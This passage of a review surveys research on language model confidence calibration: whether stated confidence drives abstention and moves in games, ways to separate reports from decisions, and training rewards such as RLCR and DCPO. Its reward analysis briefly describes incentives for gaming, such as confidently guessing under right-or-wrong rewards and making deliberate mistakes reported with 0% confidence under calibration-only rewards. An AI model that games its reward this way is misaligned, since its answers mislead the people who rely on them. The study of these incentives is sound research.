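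A system that acts on overconfident estimates may keep working on a task it can't finish. Barkan and colleagues also had ten models repair real software and asked for a new estimate after each tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten could tell success from failure significantly better at the end than after the first step.

### Beliefs and moves in games

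Games with hidden information let researchers compare a model's stated belief with both its move and the truth. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a version of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

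Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures after giving the piece at least a 50% chance of being the royal one, and the model was right once. Other models were right more often, though in fewer captures. GPT-5-mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Flash-Lite was also badly overconfident on ordinary questions in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

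The 1 in 62 figure comes from a preprint by a single author, and the sample is biased towards errors. Players tend to protect a royal piece, so the pieces a model can capture are less likely to be royal than the rest. A correct capture also ends the game, so each game can add only one success but any number of failures. Joshi found no method that reliably beat giving every piece the same probability, even a program with access to the game's internal state. The model therefore couldn't be expected to find the royal piece, but it should not have claimed that it probably had.

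This tests calibration at the moment of acting, but it doesn't show whether the belief led to the move. Another of Joshi's results suggests that it often didn't. Among 91 captures on turns when Flash-Lite had named at least two possible locations of the royal piece, 74% were of pieces it hadn't named, about the rate expected by chance. These captures weren't necessarily mistakes, since taking an undefended piece is usually good chess. In one game, the model won by capturing, for ordinary tactical reasons, a piece it had given no chance of being royal.

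Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, more directly compared the moves of three open models (12 to 14 billion parameters) with their stated beliefs in five small games, including simple forms of poker and Liar's Dice. After each move, a separate call showed the model the same position, without the move it had chosen, and asked it to assign probabilities to what the opponent might be hiding. A program then calculated which moves would have been best if those probabilities were correct.

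Depending on the model, 39% to 53% of moves were among the best for the stated belief. Random moves would have scored 36% to 38%, because some positions offer only two choices and several moves can be equally good. A model that makes the same move in every position can also match its stated belief by accident. Where the models' moves varied with the position, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5-14B and 17 points above for Mistral-Nemo, but 4 points below for OLMo-2-13B.

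The belief prompt described an opponent whose play had no weakness to exploit, while the move prompt didn't mention the opponent's skill. A model might have made a sensible move against one kind of opponent and stated a sensible belief about another. Kingston and colleagues therefore claim only that the two outputs are inconsistent, and make no claim about what the models believe.

### Why the results differ

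Only two of these studies varied the penalties or thresholds for the same kind of choice, so the others can't show whether a model's threshold changes when it should.

| Experiment | Confidence used | What the model learned about costs | Acted more at higher confidence | Threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Evidence* | Token probability and verbal | A threshold in per cent | Yes | Yes, but not to the stated level |
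| Wang and colleagues | Verbal | A penalty in points | Not clear | Hardly |
| Pal and colleagues, search tool | Token probability and verbal | To search only if unsure | Usually | Not tested |
| Barkan and colleagues | Verbal | $1 for success, −$1 for failure | Yes | Not tested |

The most obvious difference between the first two rows is that one prompt gave the threshold and the other gave a penalty. A model given λ = 9 has to work out that it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The arithmetic is easy for these models, but they may never attempt it. Related models behaved very differently in the two studies: DeepSeek-V3 came closest to weighing its confidence and the stated threshold equally, while DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the formula in only 18% of its decisions at high penalties. But the versions and the questions differed too. Neither study ran the cleanest test, which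 would give the same model the same questions, once with "answer only if you are more than 90% sure" and once with a penalty of 9.

Stating the threshold isn't always enough. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The results for Gemma therefore show what it can do with a well-chosen prompt, and a hospital that wrote its own might find that Gemma rarely abstains at thresholds below 80%. The researchers had also dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in phase 2.

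Prompt wording also matters in the other studies. When Pal and colleagues asked three open models to add a percentage confidence to their answers, the models' later reactions to being told they were wrong followed their confidence more closely. The score for this match rose by 0.19 when confidence was measured by sampling, but by only 0.01 when it was measured by token probabilities. Asking for brief answers also raised the sampling score, by 0.10, so the stated percentage may not have been the only cause. In the games, OLMo's moves in the simplest form of poker did not depend on its cards at all with one version of the prompt, but mostly did with an earlier version.

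Question difficulty explains part of the conflict. GPT-4o and Gemma got more than half of their four-option questions right, and their confidence varied widely, so a threshold could separate strong answers from weak ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models stated high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. A model that is 95% confident in nearly everything has little reason to abstain until the penalty for a wrong answer passes 19. But high confidence doesn't explain why GPT-5-nano and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 kept answering when the thresholds were far above their average stated confidence.

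The choice of confidence signal could explain more of the mismatch between confidence and decisions. Llama 3.1 8B's decisions looked perverse by one measure of confidence and sensible by another, and in *Causal Evidence* the verbal and token-based signals each predicted abstentions that the other missed. Wang and colleagues used only verbal confidence and acknowledge that some internal probability might fit the models' decisions better. That probability would have to be above 99% for almost every answer to justify answering almost everything at λ = 100. This is possible, since raw token probabilities are often extreme, but a model acting on such probabilities would be even more overconfident than its written reports suggest.

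Abstention rates also differed between models, ranging from 27% to 82% across the four models given the same instructions in phase 2 of the DeepMind experiment. Apart from some of Joshi's, all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap between stated confidence and decisions in current systems is unknown. An organisation can measure it by asking a system for its confidence first, then offering the same cases at several penalties and counting how often its choices match the confidence it stated.

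## Whether separating the report from the decision helps

If a system's decisions don't follow its stated confidence, its developers can try having it report a probability and letting something else decide how to act on it. There are four ways to do this, and evidence that one works isn't evidence that the others do.

| Separation | What changes | Example with the hospital's repair reports |
|---|---|---|
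| In time | The model states its confidence before it answers | The model estimates how many of ten reports it will mark correctly, then marks them |
| In role | The model judges an answer presented as someone else's | A new prompt shows the mark "urgent" as a colleague's and asks how likely it is to be right |
| In rule | Software compares the confidence with a threshold | The model writes "urgent, 80%" and a program sends everything below 90% to a person |
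| In architecture | One model states beliefs and another acts | One model lists what is probably wrong with the lift and another decides whom to send |

Using a separate prompt doesn't guarantee any of these. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, the prompt asking for verbal confidence came after the answer and described that answer as one the model had previously given.

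### Estimating a score before answering

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it. Their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), uses two prompts. In one, the model sees ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. In the other, it sees the same questions and gives only the answers.

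They tested three 2024 models, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. The fairest comparison is with a prompt that asks for the ten answers and the expected score together, because both methods elicit the same quantity. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over the nine sets of questions.

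| Model | Confidence in each answer | Expected score, asked with the answers | Expected score, asked separately (AFCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

Separation lowered the error for all three models, though by less than 5 points for GPT-4o. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58% reduction compared with the first column. Its results for the individual subjects show that this figure belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet, and that GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.)

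The gains were largest on the hardest questions. On expert physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration error fell from 65.0 to 16.7 points. On college biology, Llama-3-70B's rose from 5.0 to 17.1 points. Because the model got 90% of those questions right, at most 10 of the 17.1 points can be overconfidence, and the rest must be underconfidence. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's estimated score was 78% when it also gave the answers and 25% when it didn't, and its actual score was 36%. AFCE therefore seems to work largely by lowering stated confidence, which helps only where it was too high.

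An expected score is also less informative than confidence in each answer. A forecast of seven out of ten could mean a 70% chance of being right on every question, or certainty on seven questions and no chance on the other three. The hospital could use the forecast to decide whether to give the model a batch of reports, but not to choose which marks to check.

People also do better when they estimate a total. In 1991, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting found that people who were overconfident about single answers gave fairly accurate or even low estimates of how many they had got right. Asking for a total doesn't fully explain the language models' results, because Claude 3 Sonnet did worse when it estimated its score in the same prompt as its answers.

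### What a model learns by answering

The obvious objection to asking first is that working on a question provides evidence about whether the answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, treat confidence before and after reasoning as two different probabilities. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the written reasoning and $\hat{y}$ the answer, they are

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{right} \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

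A model's confidence before it attempts a question should be the chance that it will solve the question, and its confidence afterwards should be the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a question in 60% of its attempts. Before each attempt, the correct confidence is 60%. Afterwards, the model may be able to tell that some attempts went better than others, and correctly state 90% for half of them and 30% for the rest.

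Both sets of reports are perfectly calibrated, but waiting lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15. With λ = 3, the threshold for answering is 0.75. A system that has only the 60% estimate always abstains and scores 0. One that waits can give the answers it rates at 90%, each worth an average of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points. Half of its attempts reach 90%, so it averages 0.3 points per attempt.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models stated before and after answering individual questions. Confidence stated afterwards was usually better calibrated and more informative. The gains were mostly modest, and largest in mathematics, where the model has more working to judge. On logic questions, however, the two closed models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better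 when stated before answering.

This seems to contradict the AFCE results, but the experiments differ. Xu and colleagues asked older models for a total, while Kale asked newer ones about single questions. Kale also used a separate prompt for confidence after the answer, so the models never had to answer and report confidence at the same time. His results show that seeing the answer usually helps, but asking for an answer and a confidence together could still do harm.

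Asking a model to put its confidence into words may lose more information than asking before it answers. In the open models, Kale trained probes on activations from before the answer. The probes had a lower ECE than verbal confidence, by 0.18 on factual questions and 0.20 on logic, but by only 0.01 on mathematics. He then trained a second predictor on the same activations to match the estimate a probe would make after the answer. This recovered much of the improvement in calibration without the model having to answer. The predictor still can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same question, because it runs before the attempt is made.

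*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) compared confidence estimates for Qwen3-8B made before and after it answered. The later estimates had a substantially lower ECE and a higher AUROC, but the early ones were available about 1,000 to 10,000 times sooner. A system could use the early estimate to decide whether to look something up or pass the question to a stronger model, and the later one to decide whether to give the answer.

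### Judging an answer as someone else's

A model can judge its own answer as if someone else had written it, while still using the evidence in that answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this on six open models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion), and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). The questions came from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

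*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* placed each answer option either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the option was to be right. The study therefore compares identical answers, although the model hadn't chosen most of the answers presented as its own. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may explain part of the difference in stated confidence.

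The researchers also tested the *base models*, the versions from before developers trained them to follow instructions and hold conversations. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Rise in confidence when the answer was the model's own | ECE, base model | ECE, own answer | ECE, user's answer | Brier score, own answer | Brier score, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
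| Probability of "True" | 0.158 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, with confidence 0.08 to 0.22 higher in its own answers than in the user's, depending on the method. The open models also showed it on school mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without listed options, with average gaps of 0.08 to 0.20. This is the opposite of the bias that might have been expected from a model that flatters the user, which would rate the user's answers more highly.

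The comparison with base models suggests that instruction training causes most of the damage to calibration and the conversation format only a small part. Changing the prompt can't undo the damage from training. The average ECE, measured from the token probabilities of the four options, was 0.062 for the base models. Instruction training raised it to 0.193, and adding the conversation format raised it to 0.220. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 72% and then 73%.

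The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This clearly lowers the stated confidence, but a hospital would also want to know whether it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. One option in four is right, so always reporting 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. With the recommended change, two of the methods still had a worse average score than this, and the score for phrases was only slightly better.

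We can estimate how much of the improvement comes from lower numbers alone. If a model's confidence is too high by an average of $g$ and every report falls by the same amount $\delta$, the Brier score falls by

$$2\delta g - \delta^2 .$$

Each model's average excess $g$ can be no larger than its ECE. For percentages, these upper limits average 0.19, and the actual improvement was 0.195, so a uniform reduction could explain nearly all of it. A hospital could get much the same benefit by subtracting a constant from the model's reports.

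For phrases, a uniform reduction can explain at most about 0.19 of the average improvement of 0.25. The two Qwen3 models account for much of the difference between those figures. Their Brier scores fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to about 0.06, far below what any constant report could achieve. At least for those models, the remedy made the reports more informative when taken at face value. AUROC would measure the change in discrimination directly, and anyone adopting the remedy should calculate it on their own cases.

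### Letting software apply the threshold

If software applies the threshold, the model only needs to report a probability. Alternatively, the prompt can give the model everything it needs to make the decision itself. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt that asked for a verbal confidence, announced a payoff of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence $q$ satisfies $q - (1-q) > 0.4$, which means $q$ is above 70%.

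If a model abstained, a second step made it give its best guess. This showed whether it had withheld answers that would have been wrong, much as Koriat and Goldsmith's forced round did with people. The researchers then compared I-CALM with software that ranked a model's answers by verbal confidence and gave only the highest-ranked ones. They set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same share of questions from PopQA.

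*Informedness*, the last measure in the table, is the share of wrong answers a method withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. Random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given, software | Wrong answers among those given, I-CALM | Informedness, software | Informedness, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
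| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in informedness over the software threshold. Informedness fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so the average mostly reflects Llama, the weakest model. When a model's verbal confidence is poor, its decision to abstain can draw on information not reflected in its stated confidence. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was more useful, and the software threshold did slightly better for that model.

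These results support the objection that a separate rule is only as good as the confidence it receives. After the software discarded the 55% of Llama's answers with the lowest confidence, more than half of the rest were still wrong. The formula that Wang and colleagues applied outside the model had the same limitation and left every score below zero.

The researchers removed the parts of I-CALM one at a time for GPT-5 mini to see what each contributed. The ECE in this table covers both the answers given and the best guesses.

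| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given | Informedness | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| No payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| No confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 | Not available |
| No principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Asking for confidence kept the model from abstaining too often, and the payoffs and principles made it more selective. The full prompt had the highest informedness in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. It hardly changed how many questions a model got wrong when it had to answer all of them, so the improvement came from choosing which questions to answer.

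The payoffs also affected the confidence reports, lowering their ECE from 0.17 to 0.10. Calibration improved in this case, but confidence that changes with the payoffs is harder to reuse for someone whose payoffs are different.

The combined prompt also gave the researchers little control over the threshold. In a version without the principles, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers and gave 90% of its right ones. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have moved the threshold from 70% to above 99%, but the figures barely changed, to 47% and 91%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned only 1, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of its right answers.

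Software would have followed either change exactly. This is the strongest reason for separating the rule from the report, because a hospital that decides a missed gas leak is worse than it had assumed can change the threshold and know the system will apply it. Zong and colleagues themselves describe applying an outside rule, with a statistical guarantee on the share of wrong answers, to the confidence I-CALM produces.

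A hospital could combine several kinds of separation. The model would first mark a report. A new prompt would then present the mark as someone else's and ask how likely the mark is to be right, without mentioning the consequences of an error. A program would correct that probability using past cases and compare it with the threshold. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, but each step addresses a problem found in at least one of them.

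### One model for beliefs and another for actions

An agent working through many steps has to track what it knows and decide what to do. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) split these jobs between two models. They trained the pair on text adventure games, in which a player types commands to explore rooms, find objects and complete a task.

After each move, the *belief model* reads the goal, its previous list of beliefs and the new observation, and writes an updated list. Each item has one of seven expressions of certainty: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. For example, the list might record that the player is certainly in the kitchen and that the key is probably still in the living room. The belief model's instructions forbid it from writing plans or recommending moves.

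The *policy model* then chooses a move based on the goal, the list and the latest observation. It doesn't receive the earlier history, so any information about previous rooms has to come from the list. Leaving out the history also keeps the input short however long the game lasts.

Both models start as copies of the same small language model. The belief model first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, and then the two train together by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The policy model earns 1 point if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores, or zero if the format is wrong:

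- whether it added new facts and dropped outdated ones
- whether its claims and expressions of certainty fit the true state of the game, as judged by another language model
- whether it used the full range of expressions
- whether the agent completed the task, with more credit for beliefs early in the game

The belief model is therefore separate from the policy model, but its reward still depends on success. The reward also isn't a proper scoring rule, because it encourages the model to use all seven expressions even when the evidence would justify only two or three.

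When built from Qwen2.5-3B, the pair averaged 72.8% completion across three kinds of game, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. With Qwen3-4B it averaged 79.3%, compared with 74.0% for a single model trained to choose moves directly. But in the cooking games, the single model completed 75.5% and the Qwen3-4B pair 69.0%.

Singh and colleagues also tested versions with parts changed or removed.

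| Version | Games completed, Qwen2.5-3B | Games completed, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model rewarded only for task success | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Belief model not trained with the policy model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary by an untrained belief model | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The graded expressions helped, especially with Qwen3-4B, where reducing them to two lowered performance by 14 points. But none of these versions used a single model to write the graded list and then choose the move. The gain over other methods could come from keeping such a list, whichever model writes it, so the experiment doesn't show that using two models is better than using one.

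Training the two models together added more than 20 points in both cases. Part of that gain comes from training the belief model at all. It may also help that the belief model learns which facts the policy model needs, which would be an advantage of connecting belief and action rather than separating them.

More accurate beliefs didn't always lead to more success. Without the rewards for updating facts and judging them correctly, Qwen3-4B's average fell from 79.3% to 75.3%, but its success in the cooking games rose from 69.0% to 82.0%.

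The beliefs became better calibrated as a game went on. With "confirmed" counted as 100%, "possible" as 50% and "unknown" as 0%, the Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 after 14 steps. The paper describes this as better than chance, but giving every claim a 50% probability would have scored 0.25.

Some of that poor score comes from how the researchers converted the expressions to probabilities. They treated "unknown" as a probability of zero, but the belief model's instructions define it as having no evidence. Between 54% and 68% of the claims the model marked "unknown" were true, and each of those received the maximum penalty. The expressions at the top of the scale were much more reliable. At least 91% of the claims marked "almost certain" and at least 95% of those marked "confirmed" were true, although the language model that checked the claims had also supplied the training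 rewards.

### Whether a separate report loses touch with action

A confidence report that has no effect on anything could drift away from what the system acts on. Xu and colleagues found a version of this. Models stated more confidence when asked to play an "expert" and less when asked to play a "layman", but their accuracy stayed about the same. These tests used AFCE, so asking for confidence separately did not stop irrelevant details in the prompt from affecting it.

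Separating the report from the decision in time or role does not prevent such drift, because the model can still answer or act without using the number it reported. When software applies the threshold, the reported number determines what happens. Agent-BRACE similarly links the report to the action by hiding the earlier history from the policy model. Its success dropped when only two expressions of confidence were available, which suggests that its moves depended on the finer distinctions.

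A report can help an agent act well and still mislead a person who reads it. During joint training, the policy model can learn that claims marked "unknown" are true more often than not, and act accordingly. An engineer checking the same list would probably take "unknown" to mean that the agent had no idea. The belief model's confidence labels therefore need to be checked separately against what turned out to be true, even if the agent uses them successfully.

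## Training systems to report confidence: one reward or two

Agent-BRACE rewarded its belief model partly for how it expressed certainty. Developers usually train reasoning models with a much simpler reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing beats abstaining even when $p$ is 1%. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it doesn't train the model to keep that confidence accurate.

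Researchers agree that the reward should depend on confidence, but they disagree about whether to use one combined reward for the answer and the confidence or a separate reward for each.

### The incentive to guess and the stated target

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first says "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, although the second gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't help much as long as the main tests reward guessing.

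They propose writing a *confidence target* $t$ into each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. This is the earlier threshold formula solved for the penalty, so a target of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers in a similar way.

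The confidence target has to appear in the question because a hidden penalty would favour whichever model happened to be cautious enough. If the target is visible, one model can do best at every target by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. Testers can check it by comparing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at several targets, without asking the model to state its confidence.

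The arithmetic behind the incentive is hard to dispute, but better scoring can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would make errors even without the incentive. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. A confidence target could teach the model to abstain on those birthdays without teaching it the dates.

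Models may also fail to follow a target. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it switched from answering to abstaining at the wrong confidence level. Penalties hardly changed the behavior of the ten models in RiskEval. The proposed instruction gives both the threshold and the penalty, which should make it easier to follow than a penalty alone.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to follow such targets. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, mathematics problems with the proposed instruction and a target chosen at random between 0 and 1. After 60 training steps, the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. It abstained even at a target of 0, where it should always have answered.

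Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random targets add to training. The penalty may also have contributed, because it has no upper limit. At a target of 99%, one wrong answer loses 99 points, so a few problems with extreme targets could outweigh many ordinary ones. The experiment was preliminary and used one small model. A version with capped penalties might work better.

### From many targets to one reward

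Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence $q$ and let software compare it with the target. They also rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns $2t - 1$. This removes the unlimited penalty without changing which choice is better at any target.

Instead of choosing one target at random, they averaged the reward over all targets from 0 to 1. As with the Brier score, averaging over every threshold produces a squared error. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

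$$R = y - (q-y)^2 .$$

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed this reward under the name *RLCR*, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The paper reached it more directly, by subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward for a right answer.

The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as in the earlier derivation of the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

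$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

Reporting $q = p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

It isn't obvious that adding a calibration penalty would preserve this preference, and some similar rewards don't preserve it. The table shows the expected reward for an answer with an honest confidence report. The first row is for an answer that the model gives no chance of being correct and reports with 0% confidence.

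| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | Squared error only | Right-or-wrong reward plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

If the reward depends only on squared error, a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence scores better than an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage such mistakes. Adding a reward for right answers fixes the problem for squared error but not for the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no limit. Under the logarithmic score, a larger reward for right answers narrows the range of chances of success where a deliberate mistake scores better, but no finite reward eliminates it.

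For the squared error, 1 is the smallest reward for right answers that works. With a reward of $w$, the expected total is $p^2 + (w-1)p$. If $w$ is below 1, this total falls at first as $p$ rises from 0, so an answer that is certain to be wrong would again have a higher expected total than one with a small chance of being right.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model not yet trained to follow instructions. They used *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each question and is trained to make those with above-average rewards more likely. The model reasoned in writing, answered, described what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence.

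The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The "separate classifier" is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

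| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

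RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and nearly eliminated calibration error. Its stated confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for giving the average accuracy as the confidence in every answer.

The model with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. But this comparison favors RLCR, because the researchers got the other model's confidence by adding a sentence to the end of its output, and its training had never included such a request. The separate classifier is a fairer comparison because it was trained to estimate confidence. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, and RLCR's clearest advantage was better discrimination on the other datasets.

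In mathematics, the classifier did better. After training on 15,000 problems, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. RLCR matched the classifier when the model was first trained on 500 examples of how to discuss its own uncertainty, but the model's accuracy on unrelated questions then dropped to 43.8%, below the 47.8% it had before any training.

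RLCR changes both the reward and the output format, so the researchers tested each separately. When they asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to discuss its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing that discussion from RLCR's output raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the output's length by more than half. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, so a developer who wants short outputs can leave out the discussion and keep most of the improvement.

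Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model gave high confidence to answers that can't all be right. On HotpotQA, its total confidence across different sampled answers was close to 1. On less familiar questions the total was often above 1, though less so than without RLCR.

### Whether accuracy and calibration pull in different directions

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward harms accuracy. Training changes a model in small steps, and the *gradient* of a goal is the direction of change that improves performance on that goal fastest. They claim that in an overconfident model, the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions.

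Suppose a model works through half of its problems carefully, stating 100% confidence and getting 80% right. It guesses at the rest, stating 80% confidence and getting 40% right. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%. Training could lower the average confidence by making the careful attempts rarer, but accuracy would also fall, because those attempts are the most likely to be right.

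The proof, however, compares confidence with a fixed accuracy. If the model in the example only guessed, its confidence would fall to 80%, closer to the old accuracy of 60%. But its accuracy would fall to 40%, so the gap would grow from 30 points to 40. If it always worked carefully, the gap would shrink to 20 points, so a model can also become less overconfident by becoming more accurate.

The example reflects a general result. Let $c$ be average confidence, $a$ accuracy and $g$ the amount by which average confidence is higher on right attempts than on wrong ones. If calibration error is $(c-a)^2$ and accuracy can change, the calculation in the proof measures the agreement between the two gradients as

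$$2(c-a)\,a(1-a)(1-g).$$

This can't be negative for an overconfident model, because $g$ is at most 1. The conflict therefore arises only when training moves confidence towards a target that it treats as fixed.

RLCR's guarantee would hold even if the gradients really did conflict, because it covers which answer and confidence earn the most reward, not the steps training takes to reach them. With conflicting gradients, a model could lose accuracy during training or stop improving too early, even though the best possible output is both accurate and calibrated.

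RLCR's formula suggests a simpler reason for losing accuracy. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. This difference is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, whereas with the right-or-wrong reward it is always 1. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little reward from solving them.

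The accuracy results partly fit this explanation. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the right-or-wrong reward and with RLCR. On MATH-500, where the model gets about 90% right, the two accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, accuracy was 42.5% with the right-or-wrong reward and 32.8% with RLCR. In programming, accuracy with RLCR was 5 points lower on a hard test and 1 point lower on an easy one.

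But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so that gap amounts to about three problems. GRPO also usually rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which would offset part of the effect. Low confidence also can't explain why the larger Qwen3-14B lost 2.4 points on MATH-500, where it gets more than 90% of problems right.

### Two rewards for two parts of the output

Ma and colleagues propose *DCPO* (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which splits the output into two parts. The reasoning and answer earn the right-or-wrong reward, and the confidence that follows earns a reward for being close to a target. During training, each reward directly changes only the probabilities of the words in its own part, but the two parts share one set of parameters, so they can still affect each other.

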